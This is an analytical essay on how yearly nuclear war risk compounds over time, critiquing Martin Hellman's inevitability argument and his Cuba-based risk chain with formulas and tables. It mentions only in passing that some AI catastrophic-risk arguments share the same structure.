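# Compounding annual nuclear war risk, and what carries over to AI

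## How a yearly risk adds up

People usually estimate the risk of nuclear war as a chance per year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman puts the chance of a full-scale war at around 1% a year. If that figure is right and stays constant, a child born today would have a 55% chance of seeing such a war before turning 80. Since the Cold War, Hellman and others have used this arithmetic to argue that a risk that looks small in any one year eventually leads to near-certain disaster if nothing changes. Some arguments about catastrophic risk from AI have the same structure, with the risk accumulating over new models or deployments instead of years.

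States try to prevent nuclear war through deterrence. A University of Illinois glossary of nuclear terms describes this as a situation in which the threat of unacceptable destruction in response keeps one adversary from attacking another. Mutual assured destruction exists when each side has enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. That requires weapons that are ready to fire. According to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), nine states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026 and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of them on ballistic missiles at high alert. Deterrence also requires some real chance of disaster, because a threat that could never be carried out would not deter anyone. James Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that deterrence depends on the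 risk that any nuclear use might escalate to a nuclear holocaust. Deterrence can keep the yearly chance of war low, but because it relies on this risk, it can hardly reduce that chance to zero.

### Which war, and by when

Hellman refuses to write "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a time period, because the phrase is meaningless otherwise. A 10% chance is alarming over the next year but fairly reassuring over the next thousand years.

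The outcome also needs to be defined carefully. "Any nuclear use" is the broadest class and includes even a single weapon fired in a remote area as a demonstration. A limited nuclear war goes further but stays confined to a region or to a small number of weapons. A full-scale nuclear war is a large exchange between major nuclear powers. Since every full-scale war begins with a first detonation, the chance of any nuclear use is at least as high as the chance of full-scale war, and it may be many times higher.

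*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI timelines, collects nuclear forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. It summarizes them as forecasts of "imminent nuclear war" ranging from 1.6% to 17%, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters answering different questions. For the following twelve months, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and a 1.6% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine. The collection also includes an 11% forecast of a hostile detonation within two months and a 9% forecast of one in Europe within six months. The 17% is the physicist Max Tegmark's figure for global nuclear war, listed without a time period.

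In a better-specified example, forecasters at Open Nuclear Network (2026) put the probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%, or roughly 0.3% a year over the four or five years involved. This estimate covers only one pair of countries, so it isn't directly comparable to an estimate for the whole world.

In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), too, an analyst first describes classes of scenarios and then considers their probabilities. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a 2020 submission to a study ordered by Congress, Hellman estimates only the risk of full-scale war, reasoning that if this risk is already too high, that alone is reason to act. This simplifies the arithmetic, but Scouras wants small wars included in any analysis of the global risk because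 they make larger ones more likely.

### From one year to many

The annual probability, p, is the chance that the event happens at least once in a given year, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over a whole period. The way from one to the other runs through survival. If the chance of war in a year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. To get through two years the world must get through the first and then the second, so the chances multiply, giving (1 − p)². Reliability engineers use the same rule for machines: in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, a system that needs all of its independent components survives with a probability equal to the product of theirs. Here the years take the place of the components. After n years the chance of having had no war is (1 − p)^n, and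 the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Four yearly figures, each a tenth of the one before, give these totals:

| Annual probability | 10 years | 50 years | 80 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99.997% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 55.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

In the two lower rows, the total grows almost in proportion to the number of years, and cutting the yearly risk tenfold cuts the total nearly tenfold. This proportionality fails at higher yearly risks. At 10% a year, most of the risk accumulates in the first decade, and halving the yearly risk to 5% would still leave a 98% chance of war in 80 years. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% lowers the 80-year total from 55% to 33%, a large reduction but less than half. For any fixed p above zero, the total approaches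 100% as n grows, and Hellman's claim that nuclear war is inevitable on the current path is based on this.

The table also shows why a very rough estimate can still be useful. Hellman offers his 1% only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which he takes to cover anything from a third of a percent to 3% a year. Over an 85-year life, he calculates, the low end means a 25% chance of nuclear war and the high end 92%. Few people would call even the lower figure safe. If the true risk were instead one in a hundred million a year, which he gives as comparable to that of an extinction-level asteroid strike, the lifetime risk would be less than one in a million and there would be little reason for concern.

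### When multiplying is good enough

Many people skip the formula and multiply p by n, which is nearly right for small totals but far off for large ones. For example, 0.1% a year for a century comes to 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. But the physicist Richard Garwin once put the chance of terrorists setting off a nuclear explosion in a US or European city at 20% a year, and multiplying that by ten years gives an impossible 200%. Scouras does the conversion correctly, assuming the yearly chance stays constant, and gets about 90%.

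The product p × n is the average number of years with a war in a hypothetical world that recovers from each war immediately and faces the same risk the next year. At 1% a year, a century would contain one such year on average. But some centuries would have two or three, and about 37% would have none, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Multiplication overstates this chance because it counts later wars as well as the first.

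Expanding the formula shows how large the error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …

The first term of the expansion, np, is the shortcut of multiplying the yearly risk p by the number of years n, and the second term is the main correction. The shortcut always overestimates the risk. When np is small, the error is roughly np/2 as a fraction of the answer, or about 5% when np is 0.1. At 1% a year, the shortcut is fine for a decade (10%, when the exact risk is 9.6%), poor for 50 years (50%, when it is 39.5%) and misleading for an 80-year lifetime (80%, when it is 55.2%).

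Some of the best-known comparisons in this debate are slightly off because they multiply the yearly risk instead of compounding it. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman writes that a risk of 1 in 500 each year is close to 1 in 6 over an 80-year life, the odds in one turn of Russian roulette. Multiplication gives 16%, and the exact figure is 14.8%. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares a risk of 1% a year to pulling the trigger about once every 15 years, but compounding gives 18. Neither difference matters for an estimate that could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

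### Risk that changes within the year

Risk can change within a year. The hazard rate, written h(t), is the rate at which an event occurs at a given instant, given that it has not yet occurred. NIST compares it to the reading on a car's speedometer, which applies to that moment and may be different the next. IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that chance is growing. Dividing by 1 − F(t), the chance of having survived so far, makes the rate conditional on survival.

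To turn a changing hazard rate into a cumulative risk, cut the period into very short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − h(t) dt. Multiplying the slices together, as with the years before, and letting them shrink towards nothing gives a survival chance of exp(−∫h dt), and so:

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)

The integral is the area under the hazard rate curve. If the hazard rate is like a speedometer reading, the integral is the distance travelled, and the year's risk depends only on that total. Consider a hypothetical year with one month of severe crisis, when the hazard rate is 1.2 per year, and eleven quiet months at 0.005 per year. The crisis month contributes 1.2 × 1/12 = 0.1 to the integral, and the other eleven together contribute less than 0.005. The risk for the year is 9.9%, nearly all of it from the crisis month. The hazard rate can exceed 1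 because it is a rate and not a probability, just as a car can go 60 miles an hour on a one-mile trip.

When the hazard rate is constant at h, the expression becomes 1 − exp(−hn), which matches the yearly formula exactly if p = 1 − exp(−h). For small risks, p and h are nearly equal. An annual probability of 1% corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005 per year, and an annual probability of 10% corresponds to a rate of 0.105.

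### Hellman's time horizon

Hellman has found that most people think more easily in years than in percentages, so he divides 1 by the yearly risk to get what he calls a "time horizon". He explains the term in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students at Stanford University. A risk of one in a thousand each year gives a horizon of 1,000 years, and a risk of 1% a year gives a horizon of 100 years. In a comment on a Federation of American Scientists page, he applied the standard from a 1957 report by the weapons laboratory Sandia and calculated a tolerable risk of full-scale war of about 0.0005% a year, or a horizon of 200,000 years.

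The handout also compares horizons to more familiar dangers. It assumes that a full-scale war would kill most people, that a modern nuclear power plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, and that one skydive in 100,000 is fatal. On those figures, a 1,000-year horizon is like living near 1,000 nuclear plants or skydiving twice a week, and a 100-year horizon is like skydiving three times a day. Hellman suspects that most people would not accept a horizon shorter than 10,000 years.

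A horizon of 100 years sounds like a promise of 100 safe years. Hydrologists have the same problem with the term "100-year flood", which means a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a house on land with that level of risk has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" have ranged from 4 to 28 years. The agency now encourages people to use a yearly percentage instead, because the older term misleads them.

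If the risk of nuclear war is a steady 1% a year, the average wait is 100 years. The possibility of very long waits raises that average, and there is a 13% chance of going 200 years without war. The chance of war is nearly 10% in the first ten years and reaches 50% after 69 years. If 50 years pass without war and the risk is still 1% a year, the average wait from then is still 100 years.

Hellman warns his students that a 1,000-year horizon does not mean we should expect to survive 1,000 years, though he admits he sometimes speaks as if it did. His reason is that the risk varies over time, but the warning would hold even if the risk were constant, because the wait could by chance be much shorter or longer than 1,000 years. The horizon is also harder to check for nuclear war than for flooding. A river floods repeatedly, so someone with a few centuries of records can average the gaps between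 floods. The first full-scale nuclear war is the one that matters, and there may be nobody left to measure the time until another.

### What the formula takes for granted

The table and the time horizon both rest on a constant-hazard model. Hellman adopts one for the future because nobody can tell in advance when the dangerous periods will come. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The risk is the same every year.
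2. The years are independent of one another.
3. The rate is a known number, with no uncertainty around it.

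## The argument that nuclear war is inevitable, and the condition it needs

Hellman's boldest claim from the compounding formula is that nuclear war is certain to happen eventually as long as the world relies on nuclear deterrence, however small the yearly risk is and even if it changes over time. This holds if the yearly risk is constant, but if the risk changes, whether war is certain depends on how the yearly risks add up over an unlimited future.

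### Predictions from around 1960

People spoke of certainty long before Hellman offered a proof. In December 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off", and called this a certainty. The philosopher Bertrand Russell quoted Snow's words from The Times in *Civil disobedience* (1961) to support a campaign of mass protest. The political scientist Joseph Nye later wrote in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022) that Snow considered nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". This is a stronger claim than the one Russell quoted, which doesn't mention mathematics and predicts only that bombs would go off, and that could happen without a war. No country used a nuclear weapon in war during those ten years.

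Russell also quoted Oskar Morgenstern, an American defence expert, who thought thermonuclear war significantly more likely than not. The quoted sentence gives no time period, so it can't be converted into a yearly figure. Russell made a more precise prediction in an April 1961 speech, which he reprinted in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. He told young campaigners in Birmingham that they would very probably be dead within ten years unless the great powers radically changed their policies. He cited John Witchell, an engineer who had resigned from Canada's Atomic Research Board and who argued that the demand for instant retaliation put both sides on a hair trigger and made nuclear war "a statistical certainty".

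The comparison most often credited to Russell, usually without a source, is about a man on a tightrope who might well stay up for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. Russell certainly used a different comparison in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959), where he likened brinkmanship, the policy of pushing a confrontation to the edge of war, to "Chicken!", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other along a white line and each waits for the other to swerve. A tightrope walker who goes on long enough will slip by chance, whereas the drivers' danger depends on what each of them decides to do, a difference that critics of the inevitability argument later stressed.

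### Hellman's two-state model

In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), Hellman tried to prove what the earlier writers had asserted. He was then on leave from Stanford, volunteering full time for Beyond War, a peace campaign. In his model, the world is either in "global war", meaning a world war, or in "armed defense", which covers everything short of that, including limited wars. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions. It entered global war in 1914 and 1939, and returned to armed defense in 1918 and 1945.

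In Hellman's model, nuclear weapons make it impossible to recover from global war. He put the superpowers' arsenals at about 18,000 megatons, or 6,000 times all the firepower of the Second World War, and pointed to research on nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from the explosions would block out the sun for months. Global war therefore becomes an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. The term comes from the theory of Markov chains, models in which the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the present state.

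Hellman assumed that a nuclear war would end civilization, but he didn't claim to know this. He granted that others disputed parts of the evidence, and he justified the assumption by the engineer's habit of designing for the worst case when lives are at stake. The proof doesn't need the assumption, because the chance that a first global nuclear war ever happens is the same whether or not the world could recover afterwards. Treating the war as an absorbing state affects how much is at stake, since it means the world could not recover.

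Hellman concludes that, with no way back from global war, the world must end up there as long as the probability of entering it "stays bigger than zero". He illustrates this with a game in which a player tosses a coin until it shows heads and is then shot. The chance of dying within n tosses is 1 − 0.5^n, which is 50% after one toss, 75% after two and 99.9999% after twenty. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, the risk per turn is smaller, so the player tends to survive longer. The chance of death is 16.7% on the first pull, 66.5% within six and 97.4% within twenty, and it approaches 100% as the player continues.

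In "Nuclear War", a later chapter on the same theme in the book *Breakthrough*, Hellman extends the game to a revolver with 600 chambers. Someone who plays once a day has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and lasts 600 days on average. He then lists the events he counts as pulls of the trigger in "nuclear roulette": every small war that touches the interests of the great powers, every day on which a missile or a computer can fail, every military alert, and every drunk or drugged person with responsibility for nuclear weapons. Each adds a little to the total risk, and he writes that together, over a century, they make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

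That last statement covers a specific period, so whether it holds depends on the size of the annual risk. The chance of war within a century is 95% if the risk is about 3% a year, and 99% if it is about 4.5%. At Hellman's later estimate of 1% a year, the chance is 63%. Any constant risk above zero makes war certain in the long run, but near-certainty within a century requires a fairly high annual risk, and a list of possible causes doesn't show that the risk is that high.

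### A world beyond war

Hellman adds a third state to the model, "a world beyond war", as a way out. This state is also absorbing, because a world that had completely given up war as an option would not go back to either of the other states. He considered it the only way to survive. In his view, moving to a safer strategy or cutting the number of weapons would only postpone nuclear war.

He gave no probability for reaching the third state, but it is easy to see what one would do. Suppose that in every year of armed defense the chance of global war is w and the chance of moving beyond war is b, and that both stay constant. The world will eventually leave armed defense by one route or the other, and the chance that it leaves by war is

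w / (w + b)

If w is 1% and b is 4%, the chance of ever having a global war is 20%. With both at 1%, it is 50%. War is no longer certain because the world may leave armed defense before one happens, even though the annual risk stays the same for as long as armed defense lasts.

Hellman concludes that only a permanent escape from war is enough. That is a lot to ask, and his conclusion depends on his claim that any continuing risk leads to certain disaster. He writes that it doesn't matter whether the probability is one in two, one in six or one in six hundred, "or whether the probability varies with time". He is right if the risk is constant, but his claim about variation is false as stated.

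### When changing risks add up to certainty

A yearly risk of nuclear war that never reaches zero doesn't make war inevitable. Nye, summarizing the case for inevitability, writes that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but if the risk is 1% this year and halves every year, the yearly risks (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on) never add up to more than 2%. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of war at any time in the future is at most 2%.

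The general rule takes a few more steps. Call the risks in successive years p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with each one below 1, and treat the years as independent. The chance of getting through n years without war is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that the yearly risks add up to infinity. For any p, the number 1 − p is no greater than e^(−p), so the chance of survival is no greater than

exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

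As the sum grows without limit, this upper bound shrinks to zero. Eventual war is certain.

Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then after some year N, the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the chance of getting through all the later years without a war is more than one half. The chance of getting through the first N years is also above zero, because it is the product of a finite number of factors that are all above zero. Multiplying the two gives a chance above zero that war never happens.

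Eventual war is therefore certain if and only if the yearly risks sum to infinity. For a continuous hazard rate h, the equivalent condition is that the area under its curve, ∫h dt, is infinite.

Hellman's proof is flawed because it assumes only that the annual risk stays above zero. War is certain only if the risk stays high enough for its sum over the years to be infinite. This happens if the risk never drops below some fixed level, even one in a million, however much it rises and falls. Hellman's claim therefore holds for a world that alternates for ever between calm and crisis, but not for one in which the risk heads towards zero quickly enough. He was right that a single move to a lower-risk strategy only delays war, because the risk then stays at its new level. An endless series of reductions can leave a chance that war never happens, provided the risk falls fast enough.

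### How fast the risk has to fall

In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, published four years after Hellman's paper, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analysed what happens if the annual risk of war falls over time. They found that if the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk does not fall, or if the proportion by which it falls each year shrinks at a constant rate, the probability of war eventually goes to 1.

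The constant case follows from the formula for a geometric series. If the risk starts at p and falls each year by a fraction r of its current level, the yearly risks add up to p/r. For small risks this gives, to a close approximation,

eventual risk = 1 − exp(−p/r)

If the annual risk starts at 2% and falls by 5% of its level each year, it is 1.9% in the second year and about 1.8% in the third. The annual risks add up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and the chance of war over all future time is about 33%. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, the sum is 0.2 and the chance is about 18%. The risk could also be 2%/n in year n, which is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.67% in the third. The table compares these cases with a constant 2% risk.

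| Yearly risk, starting at 2% | First 100 years | First 1,000 years | All future time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 86.7% | over 99.999% | 100% |
| Falls by 5% a year | 32.9% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2%/n in year n | 9.9% | 13.9% | 100% |

War is certain in the last row, even though 2%/n drops much faster at first than the others and gives the lowest risk for the first thousand years. Its decline keeps slowing down. The third and fourth years together add more than 1% to the sum, the next four years add more than 1% again, and so do the next eight, the next sixteen, and each later doubling, so the sum grows without limit.

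If the risk of war in year n is 2%/n, war is eventually certain, but its cumulative probability passes 18% only after about 11,300 years and reaches 50% after roughly 600 trillion years, tens of thousands of times the present age of the universe. Policymakers don't need to care about certainty that remote. War can be very likely even when the annual risks add up to a finite total. If the risk started at 10% a year and fell by 2% of its level each year, war would not be certain, but its eventual probability would be over 99%.

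Hellman's chapter in *Breakthrough* describes a gambler who doubles the bet after every loss. Hellman points out that this strategy is sure to leave the gambler a dollar ahead only if the gambler has unlimited funds. With any limited sum, there is a small chance of losing everything. The inevitability of war similarly depends on unlimited time. Over any limited period, the chance of war is below 100% and depends on the actual risks.

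Eventual war can be certain even if the annual risk falls every year, if the reductions fade. Suppose the risk starts at 2% and falls by 10% of its level after the first year, 9% after the second and 8.1% after the third, with each percentage cut nine-tenths as large as the one before. The risk levels off at about 0.7% a year, which makes eventual war certain. One might expect this pattern if governments made the easy safety improvements early and then ran out of them. But war is not certain if the annual risks add up to a finite total, and some kinds of fading meet that condition. With a risk of 2%/n² in year n, for example, the percentage cuts also shrink, from 75% to 56% to 44%, but the chance of war over all time is only 3.3%.

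Avenhaus and colleagues stress that the reduction factor matters more than the starting probability. In the geometric case, a lower starting risk can partly substitute for a faster decline. With a 5% annual decline, halving the starting risk from 2% to 1% lowers the eventual risk from 33% to 18%, and doubling the rate of decline instead has about the same effect. But if the risk doesn't decline at all, even a tiny starting risk makes war certain eventually.

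Garwin made a similar calculation, which Nye quotes. If the risk is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the chance of nuclear war for all time is 5%. Nye comments that people can live moral lives with that probability. But the assumption is demanding, because the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.1% after ten years and, after about 62 years, to below one in a hundred million, Hellman's figure for an extinction-level asteroid strike. Garwin's calculation shows that nuclear war isn't mathematically inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that governments can keep cutting the risk by a fifth every year for six decades.

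### Loaded dice

In his article for The Strategist, Nye accepts that ten coin tosses are almost sure to produce a head. His main objection is that human decisions, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. He compares them to rolls of loaded dice, in which one result can change the odds on the next. People can choose to be more careful after a fright, and he argues that the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

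Nye grants that a purely accidental war might fit the coin model. But he considers such wars rare, and he thinks one might stay limited and prompt steps that make a larger war less likely. Scouras expects small nuclear wars to make larger ones more likely. Both could be right about different wars, and in either case the risk would change after the first war.

He also objects to the time scale. He writes that a 1% chance of nuclear war every 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. Compounding actually gives 87%, and reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years, but his point doesn't depend on the exact number. Over such a long period, he argues, the circumstances behind the original estimate would almost certainly have changed, and people might have more pressing worries than nuclear war.

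The objection is a good one against a constant rate, but a lack of independence doesn't by itself make war avoidable. Each annual probability is conditional on there having been no earlier war, so the yearly survival chances can be multiplied whether or not the years are independent. For example, the chance of surviving both 1962 and 1963 is the chance of surviving 1962 times the chance of surviving 1963 after having survived 1962, which takes in the lessons of the crisis. Dependence changes the annual probabilities, but the condition for eventual war to be certain is still that they sum to infinity.

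If every tenth year brought a crisis with a 5% chance of war, and the fright kept the risk down to 0.1% a year for the next nine years, the chance of war would be about 6% per decade and 45% per century. The yearly risks would not be independent, since each crisis would make the next few years safer, but war would still be certain if the cycle went on forever. Nye's mechanism would make the sum of the annual risks finite only if the caution that followed 1962 lasted and each later crisis added to it.

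Nye says only that the right choices can, in principle, reduce the probability of nuclear war. This is enough to defeat the claim that war is mathematically inevitable, because the risk could keep falling. Choices can also raise the risk. Drivers who have survived one game of Chicken may decide that the other side always swerves, and be less willing to swerve the next time.

### What a constant rate can support

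Hellman uses a constant rate because nobody can date the dangerous periods in advance, which is a good answer to one version of Nye's complaint. Suppose a decade contains nine years at 0.2% and one crisis year at 8.2%, so that the average is 1%. The chance of war over the decade is 9.8% whenever the crisis falls, compared with 9.6% for a steady 1%. Someone who knows roughly how dangerous an average year is, but not when the crises will come, can therefore treat all ten years alike and get almost the same result.

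Using a constant annual risk of nuclear war allows for not knowing when crises will happen. But it also assumes that the average risk will stay the same, even though we don't know whether crises will become rarer or less dangerous. This assumption makes little difference at first and a great deal later on. Over 20 years, a constant 1% risk gives an 18% chance of war, while a risk that starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year gives 12%. Over a century, the figures are 63% and 18%. Over 500 years, the constant risk gives 99%, while the falling one still gives 18%.

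Uncertainty about the trend doesn't make war inevitable either. If someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to stay at 1% forever or to start at 1% and fall by 5% a year, they should put the chance of eventual war at about 59%, the average of 100% in the first case and 18% in the second. To reach 100%, they would have to completely rule out every future in which the yearly risks have a finite sum. Hellman can't consistently do that, because a world beyond war is one of those futures.

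The argument still supports only a conditional claim, close to the one Russell made in Birmingham, that nuclear war will eventually happen if the danger never falls below some fixed level. Hellman often includes this condition when he writes of the "current path". The condition concerns the distant future, so it hardly matters for the next few decades. For people alive today, whether the risk starts at 1% or 0.01% a year makes far more difference than whether it then falls by 5% a year or stays constant.

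## Yearly figures built from chains of events

Nobody can measure the yearly risk by counting full-scale nuclear wars, because there haven't been any. Engineers have the same difficulty with new aircraft and reactors, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits a rare disaster into a chain of smaller events, assigns each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Some of the smaller events may have happened often enough for us to count them.

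### The Concorde

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explains the method with the example of the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, a Concorde's tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Judged by fatal crashes alone, the Concorde went from the safest airliner in the world to the most dangerous after this single crash, because it had made so few flights.

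An analyst who looked at the smaller events could have seen the danger earlier. The Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than 10% of the Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The last two steps in the chain had never happened on a Concorde, so Hellman suggests estimating their probabilities from fuel leaks and fires on subsonic airliners or supersonic military aircraft, then adjusting for differences in airflow and sources of ignition.

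The burst tyre is the initiating event, the first event in a chain that could end in catastrophe. The yearly rate of crashes from this chain is

rate of burst tyres × chance of a ruptured tank × chance of fire × chance of a crash

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the steps don't need to be independent. Suppose a fleet has five burst tyres a year, 10% of them rupture a tank, 5% of the ruptures cause a fire and half of the fires cause a crash. The crash rate is 5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125 a year, or one every 80 years on average. An analyst could work this out before any crash had happened.

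A full assessment would add the rates from other chains of events. For Concorde, those chains could start with wing cracks, which Air France found in four of its six planes the day before the crash, or with the loss of pieces of the rudder or other control surfaces, which had happened to several planes in flight.

### A crisis over Cuba

Hellman applied the method to deterrence in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), an article in the magazine of an American engineering honour society. He was working alone, so he considered only one trigger for nuclear war, a crisis involving Cuba. His Stanford University handout sets out the calculation in four steps:

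| Step | Estimate | Yearly rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The yearly figures in the last row compound to a 1.5% to roughly 33% risk of full-scale war over a 78-year life. Hellman estimates that this is at least as dangerous as living among 200 to 5,000 modern nuclear power plants.

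The first two steps use historical counts, but the last two are judgements. For the chance of nuclear use, Hellman started from estimates by American participants in the 1962 crisis, which ranged from about 1% to 50%. He discarded the lowest estimates because the officials who gave them had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or taken account of the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. If he had kept the 1% estimate, the bottom of his final range would have been 0.002% a year instead of 0.02%.

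The fourth step may be too cautious. Hellman thinks President Kennedy probably meant full-scale war when he gave his odds. In that case, the third step already covers escalation, and the yearly risk of full-scale war would be 0.2–1%. Hellman added the fourth step to avoid seeming alarmist. Together, the last two steps imply a 1–25% chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 ends in full-scale war. By 2022, Hellman put that chance above 10%.

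A Stanford news article, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman, 2009), summarized the risk more boldly, reporting that, according to Hellman, a child born today had at least a 10% risk of dying early because of nuclear war. The bottom of the range for Cuba is only 1.5%, so "at least 10%" requires either a higher estimate for Cuba or a contribution from other triggers.

### Whether the three events belong

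Hellman's first initiating event is the American deployment of nuclear missiles in Turkey from 1961, which he considers the cause of the Cuban missile crisis. It is the easiest of the three to accept because a crisis did follow.

The second is President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade of Cuba to stop suspected arms shipments to left-wing rebels in El Salvador. A blockade would have broken one of the promises that had persuaded the Soviet Union to remove its missiles in 1962. Hellman thinks the Soviets might have responded by threatening to send missiles back. But Reagan never imposed the blockade, so the event on the list is only a threat. If threats count, the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, a US-backed landing in Cuba, seems like it should too.

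The third is the American plan for a missile defence system in Eastern Europe, which Hellman says came close to causing a crisis. The connection with Cuba is presumably that Russia could respond by placing forces near the United States, as the Soviet Union did in 1962. The plan is therefore a plausible source of tension with Russia, but a weak example of an event specific to Cuba.

These doubts turn out not to affect the result. Hellman multiplies three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events, and the threes cancel:

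3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50

Without the missile defence system, the calculation would be 2/50 × 1/2, which is also 1/50. With ten more events that did not lead to a crisis, it would be 13/50 × 1/13, again 1/50. However many such events are listed, the product of the first two steps is just the rate of one Cuban crisis in 50 years.

Splitting the chain into steps helps much more in the Concorde case. Engineers had many burst tyres to count, and enough punctured fuel tanks to estimate how often a burst tyre led to one. Hellman has one crisis, and dividing its history into two steps adds no information about how often such crises happen. His list of initiating events would be useful if there were separate evidence about how often such events become crises. Hellman considers whether governments learned from 1962, which would make his figure of one in three too high, but he treats the two later events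 as evidence against this and keeps the figure.

### How far off the inputs could be

Three events in 50 years is a small sample. If the events follow a Poisson process, arriving independently at a constant average rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.2% to 17.5% a year. At a rate of 1.2%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more events in 50 years, and at 17.5%, only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. The "one in three" figure is even less certain, because one crisis in three events is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from 0.8% to 91%.

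Because the number of events cancels, the interval for the crisis rate is more useful. One crisis in 50 years is compatible with a rate from 0.05% to 11% a year. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from a crisis rate of 2% a year and a 22% chance at each of the last two steps (the geometric mean of 10% and 50%). These starting values give a 0.1% yearly risk of full-scale war.

| Input changed | Range | Yearly risk of full-scale war |
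|---|---|---|
| Rate of initiating events | 1.2–17.5% a year | 0.02–0.3% |
| Share that become crises | 0.8–91% | 0.003–0.3% |
| Rate of crises, estimated directly | 0.05–11% a year | 0.003–0.6% |
| Chance of nuclear use | 10–50% | 0.04–0.2% |
| Chance of nuclear use, keeping the lowest odds from 1962 | 1–50% | 0.004–0.2% |
| Chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.04–0.2% |

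Hellman's published range covers a factor of 25, all of it from the two judgements. It leaves out uncertainty in the crisis rate, which alone could vary by a factor of more than 200. He says that 1% or 4% a year would also be defensible for the crisis rate and would make little difference, but the historical record allows a much wider range.

If the crisis rate and both of Hellman's judgements were at the bottom of their ranges, the risk of full-scale war would be about 0.0005% a year, or 0.04% over 78 years. If all three were at the top, it would be about 2.8% a year, or 89% over 78 years. Neither extreme is likely, since every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even the low figure is five times the risk Hellman assumes for a single nuclear power plant, though it is also about the level he calculated as tolerable from Sandia's 1957 standard. The chain is decent evidence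 that deterrence is riskier than a reactor, but its range is too wide to show whether a child born today is likely to see a nuclear war.

### When the result is a lower bound

Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it covers only crises over Cuba. War could also start from a crisis over Georgia or after a nuclear terrorist attack. Other triggers can only add to the total risk, so it must be at least as high as the risk from Cuba.

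The real risk from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is a lower bound on the total risk, but Hellman has only an estimate of it. If that estimate is too high, the total could be below his range even with every other trigger included. The danger may also have fallen. A count from 1960 to 2010 is evidence about the average risk in those years, and it gives a lower bound for today only if crises are still about as frequent and as dangerous.

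The choice of Cuba is also a problem, because Hellman picked it knowing that the worst crisis of the Cold War had happened there. The same method applied to most other places would have found no crises. Cuba could reasonably stand in for superpower crises anywhere, but then the 2% would already include some of the risk from other places, and adding a separate figure for Georgia would count part of that risk twice. The estimate is a lower bound only if 2% a year is a fair rate for Cuba in particular.

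### False alarms during a crisis

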